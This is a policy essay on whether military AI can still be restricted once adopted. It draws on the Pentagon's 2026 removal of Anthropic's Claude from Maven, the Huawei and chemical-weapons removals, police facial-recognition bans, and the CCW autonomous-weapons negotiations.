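Some of the best evidence that integration is slow comes from inside the Pentagon. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official said in September 2026 that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) or use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. This is one person's experience, and it seems to conflict with the Department of War's (2026) claim that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform within six months, though the official and the department may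 mean different things by "agent". Stanley worries more broadly that the department doesn't have enough computing power for everything people want to do with AI.

A twelvefold gap with the commercial world would matter more for whether the Pentagon is using AI well than for how soon the window for restricting AI closes, since armies can depend on outdated software too. Maven's dates give some support to both sides. It reached live use in less than a year, which is as fast as Kreps and Sullivan would expect, but its main platform took nine years to get a permanent budget line, which fits the view that integration is slow.

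Those dates also roughly show when restriction got harder. In Maven's first year, the armed forces could have given it up with almost no disruption. As late as May 2024, the contract covered thousands of users at five commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). Most of the growth in users, money and allied purchases came in the two and a half years after that. If dependence closes the window for restriction, Maven's window stayed fairly wide for about seven years and has narrowed quickly since, so an assessment made in 2023 would have greatly underestimated the pace.

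### Contracts, data centres and voters

Stanley describes Maven as software as a service, which means the department rents it and has little sunk cost in it, but the permanent budget line makes it harder to drop. For 2027, the department has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the main platform for commanding forces as well as finding targets, it "would lock them in for a decade".

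Other contracts spread the money among several companies. In September 2026 the army placed $192 million in orders with Palantir and the weapons company Anduril for eight units of TITAN, an intelligence system, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). In 2025 the department signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan sees this as a sign that the army can afford to waste money. The contracts also give each of these companies something to lose from a restriction.

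Data centres commit the department more than software does. It can't train models on classified data in commercial centres, so Mazol is seeking money from Congress for a programme called AI Arsenal, in which contractors would run secure centres owned by the government. Part of what the department now spends on renting would go instead to buildings and chips that it would have to justify using. The same centres could run logistics or weather forecasts, so they would commit the department to AI in general more than to using it to choose targets.

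Mazol calls AI Arsenal one of the department's "prime legislative objectives", so the Pentagon is itself lobbying for the infrastructure. Companies have influence too. Burger points out that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is close to the vice-president. That is a good reason for scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the friendship won Maven its budget line. Probasco's simpler explanation is that people like the software. Both the friendship and the software's popularity could help keep Maven in place.

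In an April 2026 paper, ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that growing dependence on AI leaves Congress limited time to make rules on human oversight a condition of fielding. Garcia draws a similar conclusion for the world, and neither says how much time is left. That time has passed for Maven, which is already in daily use, so any rule would now mean changing the existing system. The Pentagon's top AI officer has little sympathy for slowing down, and told Graham that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

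In local votes in November 2026, US voters opposed data centres. This political resistance mostly affects commercial projects. Air University reports that Hegseth has said the department will pursue computing power on its own military bases, where towns have much less say. If commercial construction slows, the shortage that worries Stanley will get worse, and the Pentagon will have to decide which users go without. It would probably ration chatbots that fill in travel forms well before it rationed Maven.

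## Whether technology already in use can be taken out

While Maven was spreading through the US armed forces in 2026, the Pentagon was removing one of the AI models inside it, Claude, which is made by the American company Anthropic. On 27 February the government ordered the armed forces to stop using Claude, and in early October the Pentagon announced that they had stopped.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is well documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its records. But the Pentagon replaced it with rival models, so the case mostly shows how fast a military can change suppliers. The best evidence on giving up a capability altogether concerns nerve gas and police cameras.

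### The dispute over two limits

According to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on classified US networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the uncontested facts. US intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. Their terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

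Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. At first, the Pentagon saw no security problem in the limits. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move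 to another supplier.

Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon objected instead to a company setting the limit. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) also complained that the boundaries of the two categories were unclear and that the military could not negotiate every doubtful case with a supplier.

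On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and indispensable to it. Anthropic refused two days later.

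### How the removal went

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon | 0 |
| 28 February | The war on Iran begins | 1 |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | 4 |
| 5 March | A Pentagon memo gives all units 180 days to remove its products | 6 |
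| 17 March | The Pentagon's AI chief expects it to take over a month to start the transition | 18 |
| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing replacements | 101 |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% has moved | 195 |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon | 210 |
| Early October | The Pentagon announces the end of use | About 220 |

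Civilian offices dropped Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor who said that ten defence start-ups in his firm's portfolio had stopped using Claude for defence work within days and were replacing it.

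The armed forces took much longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that they were still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran nearly three weeks after the order. Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months while forbidding other military contractors to deal with it. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction, which is also the best evidence in the affair that the military depended on Claude. If Hegseth could have managed without it for a month, he would probably not have used software from a company he had just called a security risk in a war.

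Removing Claude took time partly because it was built into many separate systems. Technicians had to take out the integrations one at a time, according to Scientific American, and any replacement needed security approval before it could go on a classified network. An expert quoted there said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Anthropic's rivals faced the same wait where there was nothing to remove. ChatGPT took 203 days from its announcement to reach the unclassified GenAI.mil portal, almost as long as the whole removal of Claude. So waiting for approval may explain more of the seven months than any difficulty in separating Claude from military work.

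The official dates are less exact than they look. In September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources contradicted him. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Michael's account is consistent with that only if Maven moved before the other systems or soon after the report. He also didn't say what the 90% was a percentage of. If it was a share of systems, the remaining 10% could have included the hardest ones to move.

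Even so, the Pentagon finished only about a month after the memo's deadline of 1 September. The removal may not have covered all of Anthropic's models. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity, and the California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. If those reports were right, one part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while the others were removing the old ones.

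The lawsuits had little effect on the timetable. Anthropic brought two because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. An appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which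 was still pending in November.

Neither court could have kept Claude in service. The California judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, and objected only to the penalties the Pentagon had added.

### The capability stayed

By September soldiers using Maven had Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael said they liked ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. His account is good evidence that soldiers still had a language model, but weak evidence about quality, because he was defending his own decision. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic, and that the main aim now was to have several. The Pentagon can therefore change suppliers more easily than it could in February, and it has even less reason to practise working without such models.

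The official figures on changing models don't account for what users have to relearn. Each AI model makes its own kinds of mistake, and Scientific American notes that people who have used one for months learn to expect them. An officer who knew when to distrust Claude has to learn the same thing about ChatGPT, and during a war has to do so while making real decisions.

To give up the capability, the Pentagon would have had to run Maven permanently without a language model. That would have been a modest sacrifice, because Claude summarised information, while other AI models pick out possible targets in Maven's video. Staff officers would have gone back to reading and summarising reports themselves. The Pentagon never seems to have considered this. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, describes generals and combatant commanders calling small AI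 companies that April to find another supplier.

The dispute also complicates the idea that governments refuse restrictions because of what they would have to give up. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, accepting Anthropic's limits would have required it to give up very little. It chose instead to replace a model it was using in a war, so the difficulty of switching did not protect the supplier. Michael's complaint about unclear boundaries may mean that the limits were more of a burden than the official line suggested, or the Pentagon may have wanted to keep autonomous weapons open as an option. Either way, the obstacle in February 2026 was the government's refusal to let someone else decide, and it would probably have refused just as firmly before it had installed Claude.

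### Why the supplier's limits gave way

Anthropic had about as much leverage as a supplier could hope for, because by Michael's own account the Pentagon depended on its model alone, and a war was about to start. That leverage lasted only until another company's model was approved.

On the day of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. OpenAI and the Pentagon said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat. Still, when two companies hold similar views, the buyer needs only one of them to sign to get a model.

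If every leading developer had refused together, the Pentagon would have faced a harder choice between using weaker models and invoking the Defense Production Act. But a joint refusal would be hard to sustain, because each company would gain by being the first to break it. The companies also could not have known whether the Pentagon was keeping to their terms, including Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare.

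Suppliers are now likely to be more cautious about seeking similar limits in their contracts. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Vincent reports that the 17 former national security officials who supported a rehearing called the designation a warning to other contractors. People who want lasting limits on military AI will have to get them through legislation or treaties, and can't count on a company's terms of service to preserve limits in the meantime.

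### Huawei equipment

Replacing a supplier has been slower in American and British phone networks. Both governments decided that equipment from the Chinese company Huawei could let Beijing spy on or disrupt their networks, and they wanted it replaced without reducing the number of phone masts.

A US law of March 2020 created a programme to pay small carriers, many of them rural, to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission approved claims of about $4.98 billion, so it could pay carriers only about 40% of what the work would cost. Many said they could not finish, and some kept the old equipment running. Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, almost five years after the law passed.

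The British government had planned to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July 2020, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from the chips it needed. It told operators to buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. It expected this and its earlier restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

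Ericsson and Nokia already made equivalent equipment, so finding a substitute for Huawei was no harder than finding one for Claude. Installing it was harder, because someone has to climb each mast and a new 5G antenna often has to match the older 4G equipment beside it. Replacing one supplier's 5G could therefore mean replacing its 4G as well. An AI model runs on a server, and another model can be adapted to use the same interface. Seven and a half years is therefore a poor guide to how long an army needs to change AI suppliers, though it might be a fair guide for AI chips soldered into missiles or drones.

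### The American chemical stockpile

The United States gave up its chemical weapons completely. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy its old stockpile of about 30,000 tons of nerve and mustard agent. The army expected to finish by 1994 for about $1.7 billion. It destroyed the last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The programme cost about $40 billion, more than twenty times the first estimate, without adjusting for inflation.

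The programme ended by removing the capability, though it began as a way to replace old weapons with better ones. The same 1985 law let the army make new chemical weapons that were safer to store because they kept two less dangerous ingredients apart until firing. The government stopped making these in 1990, and the following year President George H.W. Bush promised to give up chemical weapons altogether once the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force.

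The army's reliance on gas accounts for hardly any of the 38 years, since it could have fought a war without the stockpile at any point in that period. Work was slow because some of the rockets leaked, people living near the depots feared the incinerators, and Congress forbade moving the weapons across state lines, so the army had to build a plant at almost every site. In the 1990s Congress also held up work in Kentucky and Colorado while officials looked for an alternative to burning.

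The history therefore shows that a government can give up a capability it has held for decades, provided its forces have stopped needing it. It is a poor guide to how long removing AI would take or how much it would cost, because most of the time and money went on safe disposal, whereas an army could delete targeting software in an afternoon. The removal would be harder to verify, because international inspectors could watch a rocket being cut up and know it was gone for good, but they could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the software.

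### Police facial recognition

American cities have tried to restrict facial recognition software both before and after police began using it. The software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known people. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large city to ban its own departments from using it. Boston followed in June 2020, when its police said they did not use the technology and doubted its accuracy.

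These early bans were easy to pass, but even San Francisco's soon had to accommodate technology already in use. City employees carried iPhones, which unlock by recognising the owner's face, and officials had to amend the law within months to let staff keep them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had also asked other police forces to run facial recognition searches for them, which is a way for officers to get results from a tool their city has stopped buying.

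Governments that acted later had more trouble. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, shortly after its police admitted using it. Violent crime then rose, and in July 2022 the city council allowed searches again for serious crimes. The Washington Post found in 2025 that the police had also been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which the new rules did not appear to permit. Local police in Virginia had also used the technology before a law that took effect in July 2021 barred them from using it without the legislature's permission. A year later the state allowed it again, on conditions that included at least 98% accuracy in government tests.

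This is roughly what we would expect if adoption closes the window. Detectives who had used the software could describe cases it had helped solve, while police in Boston had no such stories. But Minneapolis banned facial recognition in 2021, although its police were already using it, and kept the ban through the same rise in crime. Cities also choose when to act, and those that banned the technology early may have been the ones whose voters disliked it most. New Orleans had one of the highest murder rates in the country, so its police may have valued the tool more regardless of how long they had used it.

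The police could obey these bans at once because detectives had never stopped using older methods, such as interviewing witnesses and showing them photographs. The bans were also easy to reverse, since a force could take out a subscription and start searching again within days, and such bans last only as long as they have political support.

### What makes a removal easy

| Removal | What replaced it | Deadline | Time taken or allowed | Cost |
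|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Pentagon | Rival models | 180 days, missed by about a month | About 7 months | Unknown |
| Huawei, small US carriers | Rival equipment | Extended for lack of money | Nearly 5 years to full funding | $4.98 billion |
| Huawei, British 5G | Rival equipment | End of 2027 | About 7½ years | Up to £2 billion, with delays |
| US chemical stockpile | Nothing, though other weapons could do its job | 1994, missed by 29 years | 38 years | About $40 billion |
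| Facial recognition, city police | Ordinary detective work | Usually immediate | Days, with some bans loosened within two years | Little |

A substitute was available in every case. That may explain why governments attempted the removals, but it can't explain why some took so much longer than others. It also means that none of these cases shows what happens when an organisation has to give up something it has no substitute for.

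Modular design probably explains most of the difference in how quickly Claude and Huawei equipment can be replaced. The open, modular systems that Hegseth demanded in January 2026 should make the next switch between AI suppliers even faster, but they won't make it any easier to give up the AI capability itself.

Funding mattered most when those who had to do the work couldn't afford it, as with the rural carriers. The army's programme to destroy its chemical weapons had plenty of money and still finished decades late. Deadlines have also had mixed results. The Pentagon nearly met its own deadline because the official who set it also ran the organisation that had to meet it. Congress set a deadline for destroying the chemical stockpile, but it could not make Kentucky residents accept an incinerator.

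An organisation needs staff who can still work the older way if it means to do without a technology, but hardly needs them if it is only changing suppliers. The Claude dispute came early enough that the Pentagon still had such staff. It had used the model for about two years, so most of the officers who relied on it in February 2026 had done the same work without it in 2023. They could probably have gone back to the old way with a few weeks of practice, which will not be true of officers who start their careers with Maven.

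## The autonomous weapons talks as a test

The limit on lethal autonomous warfare that Anthropic failed to keep in its Pentagon contract resembles one that most governments want in a treaty. The parties to the CCW agreed in November 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons, more than six years before drones in Libya may have chosen human targets in battle. They still have no treaty. The talks are testing whether an early start makes a restriction easier to get, although armies had already used simpler autonomous weapons for decades by 2013.

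### Two timelines

Experts met informally once a year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which has met every year since.

| Years | The talks | The weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | None | Armed forces field air defences that can fire automatically; Israel fields the Harpy drone |
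| 2012–13 | CCW parties agree to discuss autonomous weapons | The Pentagon issues its first policy on them |
| 2014–16 | Three informal meetings, then a formal expert group | |
| 2020–21 | A review conference asks the group for "possible measures" | Kargu-2 drones attack retreating troops in Libya |
| 2022–24 | The parties ask for "elements of an instrument" | Russia uses the Lancet drone widely in Ukraine; a Ukrainian company reports autonomous attacks |
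| 2025 | The parties' annual meeting lasts 31 minutes | |
| 2026 | The group agrees on the elements, and the parties ask it to draft an instrument | Campaigners report autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine |

The group's task has slowly become more definite. In 2021 the parties told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that this mandate fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed after eight years of discussion. In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Their 2025 meeting added little. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

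The weapons are harder to date. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, treat the Israeli Harpy as an early autonomous weapon. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that searches for enemy radars and crashes into them, and has been in use since the late 1980s. They worry less about the Harpy than about newer drones because it follows simple rules and behaves predictably. A neural network trained on pictures of tanks in a forest may fail in a desert, and its operators may not realise.

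The best-known case of a newer drone comes from Libya. In a March 2021 report, UN investigators wrote that forces allied to the Libyan government had hunted retreating troops a year earlier with drones that included the Turkish Kargu-2. The investigators said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. But they did not say whether the Kargu-2 had attacked anyone without such a link, and the manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack.

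The first claim in Ukraine came in October 2023, when Saker, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that its Scout drones had carried out a small number of attacks on Russian vehicles without human oversight. Saker had a commercial reason to say so. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say only that Russia's Lancet "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. Even a thorough investigator would struggle to confirm such claims, because some drones can switch between human and automatic control during a mission, and the wreckage may look the same either way.

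A more limited form of autonomy is better documented. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and the drone's software steers the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, Ukraine would need five times as many drones to hit as many targets without the guidance, which is a good measure of its dependence. But because a human still chooses the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the definition that most diplomats use.

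Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list 26 military AI systems publicly documented up to 2024, 14 of which armed forces had deployed. The list includes both command software and vehicles, and many of the systems don't choose their own targets. All six deployed aircraft come from Russia, Iran, Turkey or Ukraine. A treaty that satisfied the United States would therefore leave out many of the governments already using such drones.

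### The draft text of September 2026

The expert group spent three years on its draft elements under a Dutch chair. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 did a year later.

The United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions in the final week (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Washington also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down".

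The adopted text still defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. The definition excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the particular target and timing. Under the text, states should keep such weapons under a responsible human command, limit where, for how long and against what they operate, and be able to shut them off where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The text adds that responsibility for using a weapon can't pass to a machine.

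Most of this restates law that already applies to every weapon. The ICRC complained that the group had agreed on no specific prohibitions. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support in the group, but the final text does not include it.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November for their seventh review conference, with the expert group's mandate about to expire. Support for a treaty was broad, though the counts vary with the question asked. In October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the parties to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to the Japanese news site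 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Jurist reports that midway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

In a working paper dated 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or to need new prohibitions. It said non-binding rules would be quicker to adopt and to update as the technology changed, and would avoid one set of rules for countries that ratified a treaty and another for everyone else. Seven other states, led by Austria, asked for a treaty within a year.

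| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal at the conference | Protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference went badly from the first morning, when Russia blocked the agenda. The delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, though Løvold wants a treaty and relies partly on hallway reports of closed meetings.

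Early in the week, a clear majority supported the compromise proposal for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters then made concessions through the night, first accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, and later dropping the presumption.

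At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone, and the delegates had agreed.

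The final document therefore asks the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group has to spell out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, consider whether that law needs further development, and recommend a legal form for the instrument. It will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will report progress to the parties that November. Its report is due at the parties' 2028 meeting, when they are next due to consider whether to adopt a binding protocol. The mandate provides 20 days of meetings over two years, five fewer than the seven states wanted in 2027 alone.

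*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. The Swiss view has some merit, because the group now has to write an instrument rather than just list what one might contain.

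The lost word may matter less than the attention it received suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the assembly adopted one. But that mandate named a convention from the start, and the committee could vote if it failed to reach consensus. The autonomous weapons mandate neither names a convention nor allows a vote, and supporters of a treaty gave up on naming one while Russia was still objecting to the verb.

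### Practice before law

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that armed forces often create norms, or shared standards of what counts as appropriate, as they design, test and use weapons. They usually do so without public debate or any intention of setting a standard. Diplomats in Geneva, by contrast, usually assume that states will settle the rules first and armies will then follow them. If officers in many countries come to treat a certain level of human supervision as normal, negotiators are likely to start from that level when they ask how much a treaty should require.

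Bode tested this with Tom Watts (not the Watts who proposed six criteria for restricting weapons) in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems. Armed forces began automating these systems decades ago because a crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Bode and Watts examined how the operator's job had changed, along with several disasters, including one in 1988 when American forces shot down an Iranian airliner. They concluded that operators need to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around them, and have the time and confidence to question the machine, and they found that automation had weakened all three.

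One of their cases is the American Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq war. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had identified the plane as an enemy missile. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American navy fighter and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory board found that the operators' procedures were largely automatic and that their training had taught them to trust the software. The operators had the formal authority to stop either launch, but little time or reason to do so.

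Bode and Watts argue that armed forces accepted this thin kind of control and that it became a standard nobody had voted for. If they are right, part of the window closed in the 1980s, about thirty years before the talks began. By 2013 it was too late to ask the major navies whether a machine should ever select and attack a target with a human merely watching, because they had already bought equipment that works this way.

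The American working paper of November 2026 is unusually direct support for the argument that adoption makes weapons harder to restrict. It cited "State practice in using autonomy in weapon systems" as evidence that such weapons can reduce the risk to civilians, and hence that new prohibitions are unnecessary. The expert group's definition may be another sign. It excludes drones whose pilots choose the target and the moment of attack, and therefore much of what Ukraine's drone units do every day. Negotiators may simply have wanted a narrow definition, but a narrow definition also suits armies that already have these drones.

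The argument has limits. An automatic gun that shoots at missiles approaching a ship is very different from a drone that hunts people, and campaigners concentrate on weapons that target people. Accepting the ship's gun in 1985 did not commit anyone to accepting the drone. Practice can also be challenged. The group warned about automation bias, the problem that Bode and Watts found in air defence crews, so the talks have at least recorded a common military habit as a danger. It is also difficult to prove that practice created a norm, since armies might behave alike simply because they face the same missiles.

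### The Pentagon's own rule

The United States wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons a year before the CCW took up the subject. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level. It also requires realistic testing and makes senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

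The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people often think it does. A weapon that passes both reviews can go into service, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon claimed that its policy already barred such weapons. That claim went well beyond the directive, which may help explain why Anthropic did not want to rely on the policy alone.

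The directive also exempts weapons from senior review if they defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision and don't select people as targets. These are much the same systems that Bode and Watts studied. In 2012 the Pentagon wrote an existing practice into policy and applied the new scrutiny to weapons it did not yet have. That was an early rule of a sort, and it was easier to adopt than a treaty because only one department had to agree.

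The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its Pentagon contract. But it had become easier to set aside, because Hegseth's new board can waive internal requirements like this one to speed up AI adoption. Hegseth could also rewrite it without asking Congress. An early rule that one official can suspend may not hold once the weapons it was written for are ready.

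### Human control over nuclear launch

Governments have made more progress on a much narrower restriction, requiring a human to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to that decision. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a single sentence that defined no terms and provided for no inspections.

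The American defence authorisation act for 2025 also states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. A stricter bill introduced in 2023 would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

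Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's version would go far beyond the Lima sentence, since it would cover Maven and every system like it. But without agreed wording, neither government can accuse the other of breaking it.

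The contrast between nuclear launch and autonomous weapons fits the usefulness view better than the others. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for retaliating after its leaders were dead, but even that system left the last step to officers in a bunker. When nuclear powers promised to keep the launch decision under human control, they had shown little wish to automate it. But no nuclear power is known to have integrated AI into that decision, so the case is also consistent with the view that adoption closes the window.

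### How the three views explain the outcome

On the adoption view, the talks failed because militaries fielded the weapons before negotiators could agree on restrictions. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position hardened over the six months before September 2026. Those months included a war in which US forces relied heavily on AI. In December 2024 the United States had voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, though it asked only for more consultations. By October 2026 the United States was voting against such resolutions. Support for voluntary rules fell over the same period. According to Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a plan for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor, and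 the United States was not one of them.

But American opposition to a treaty is much older than most of this adoption. The US government already argued in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) that the law of war provided "a robust and coherent system of regulation" for weapons. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty. The United States has changed its tone and some of its votes, but three administrations have refused to negotiate a treaty. The recent hardening also coincided with a change of government, which may explain it just as well as any growth in dependence does.

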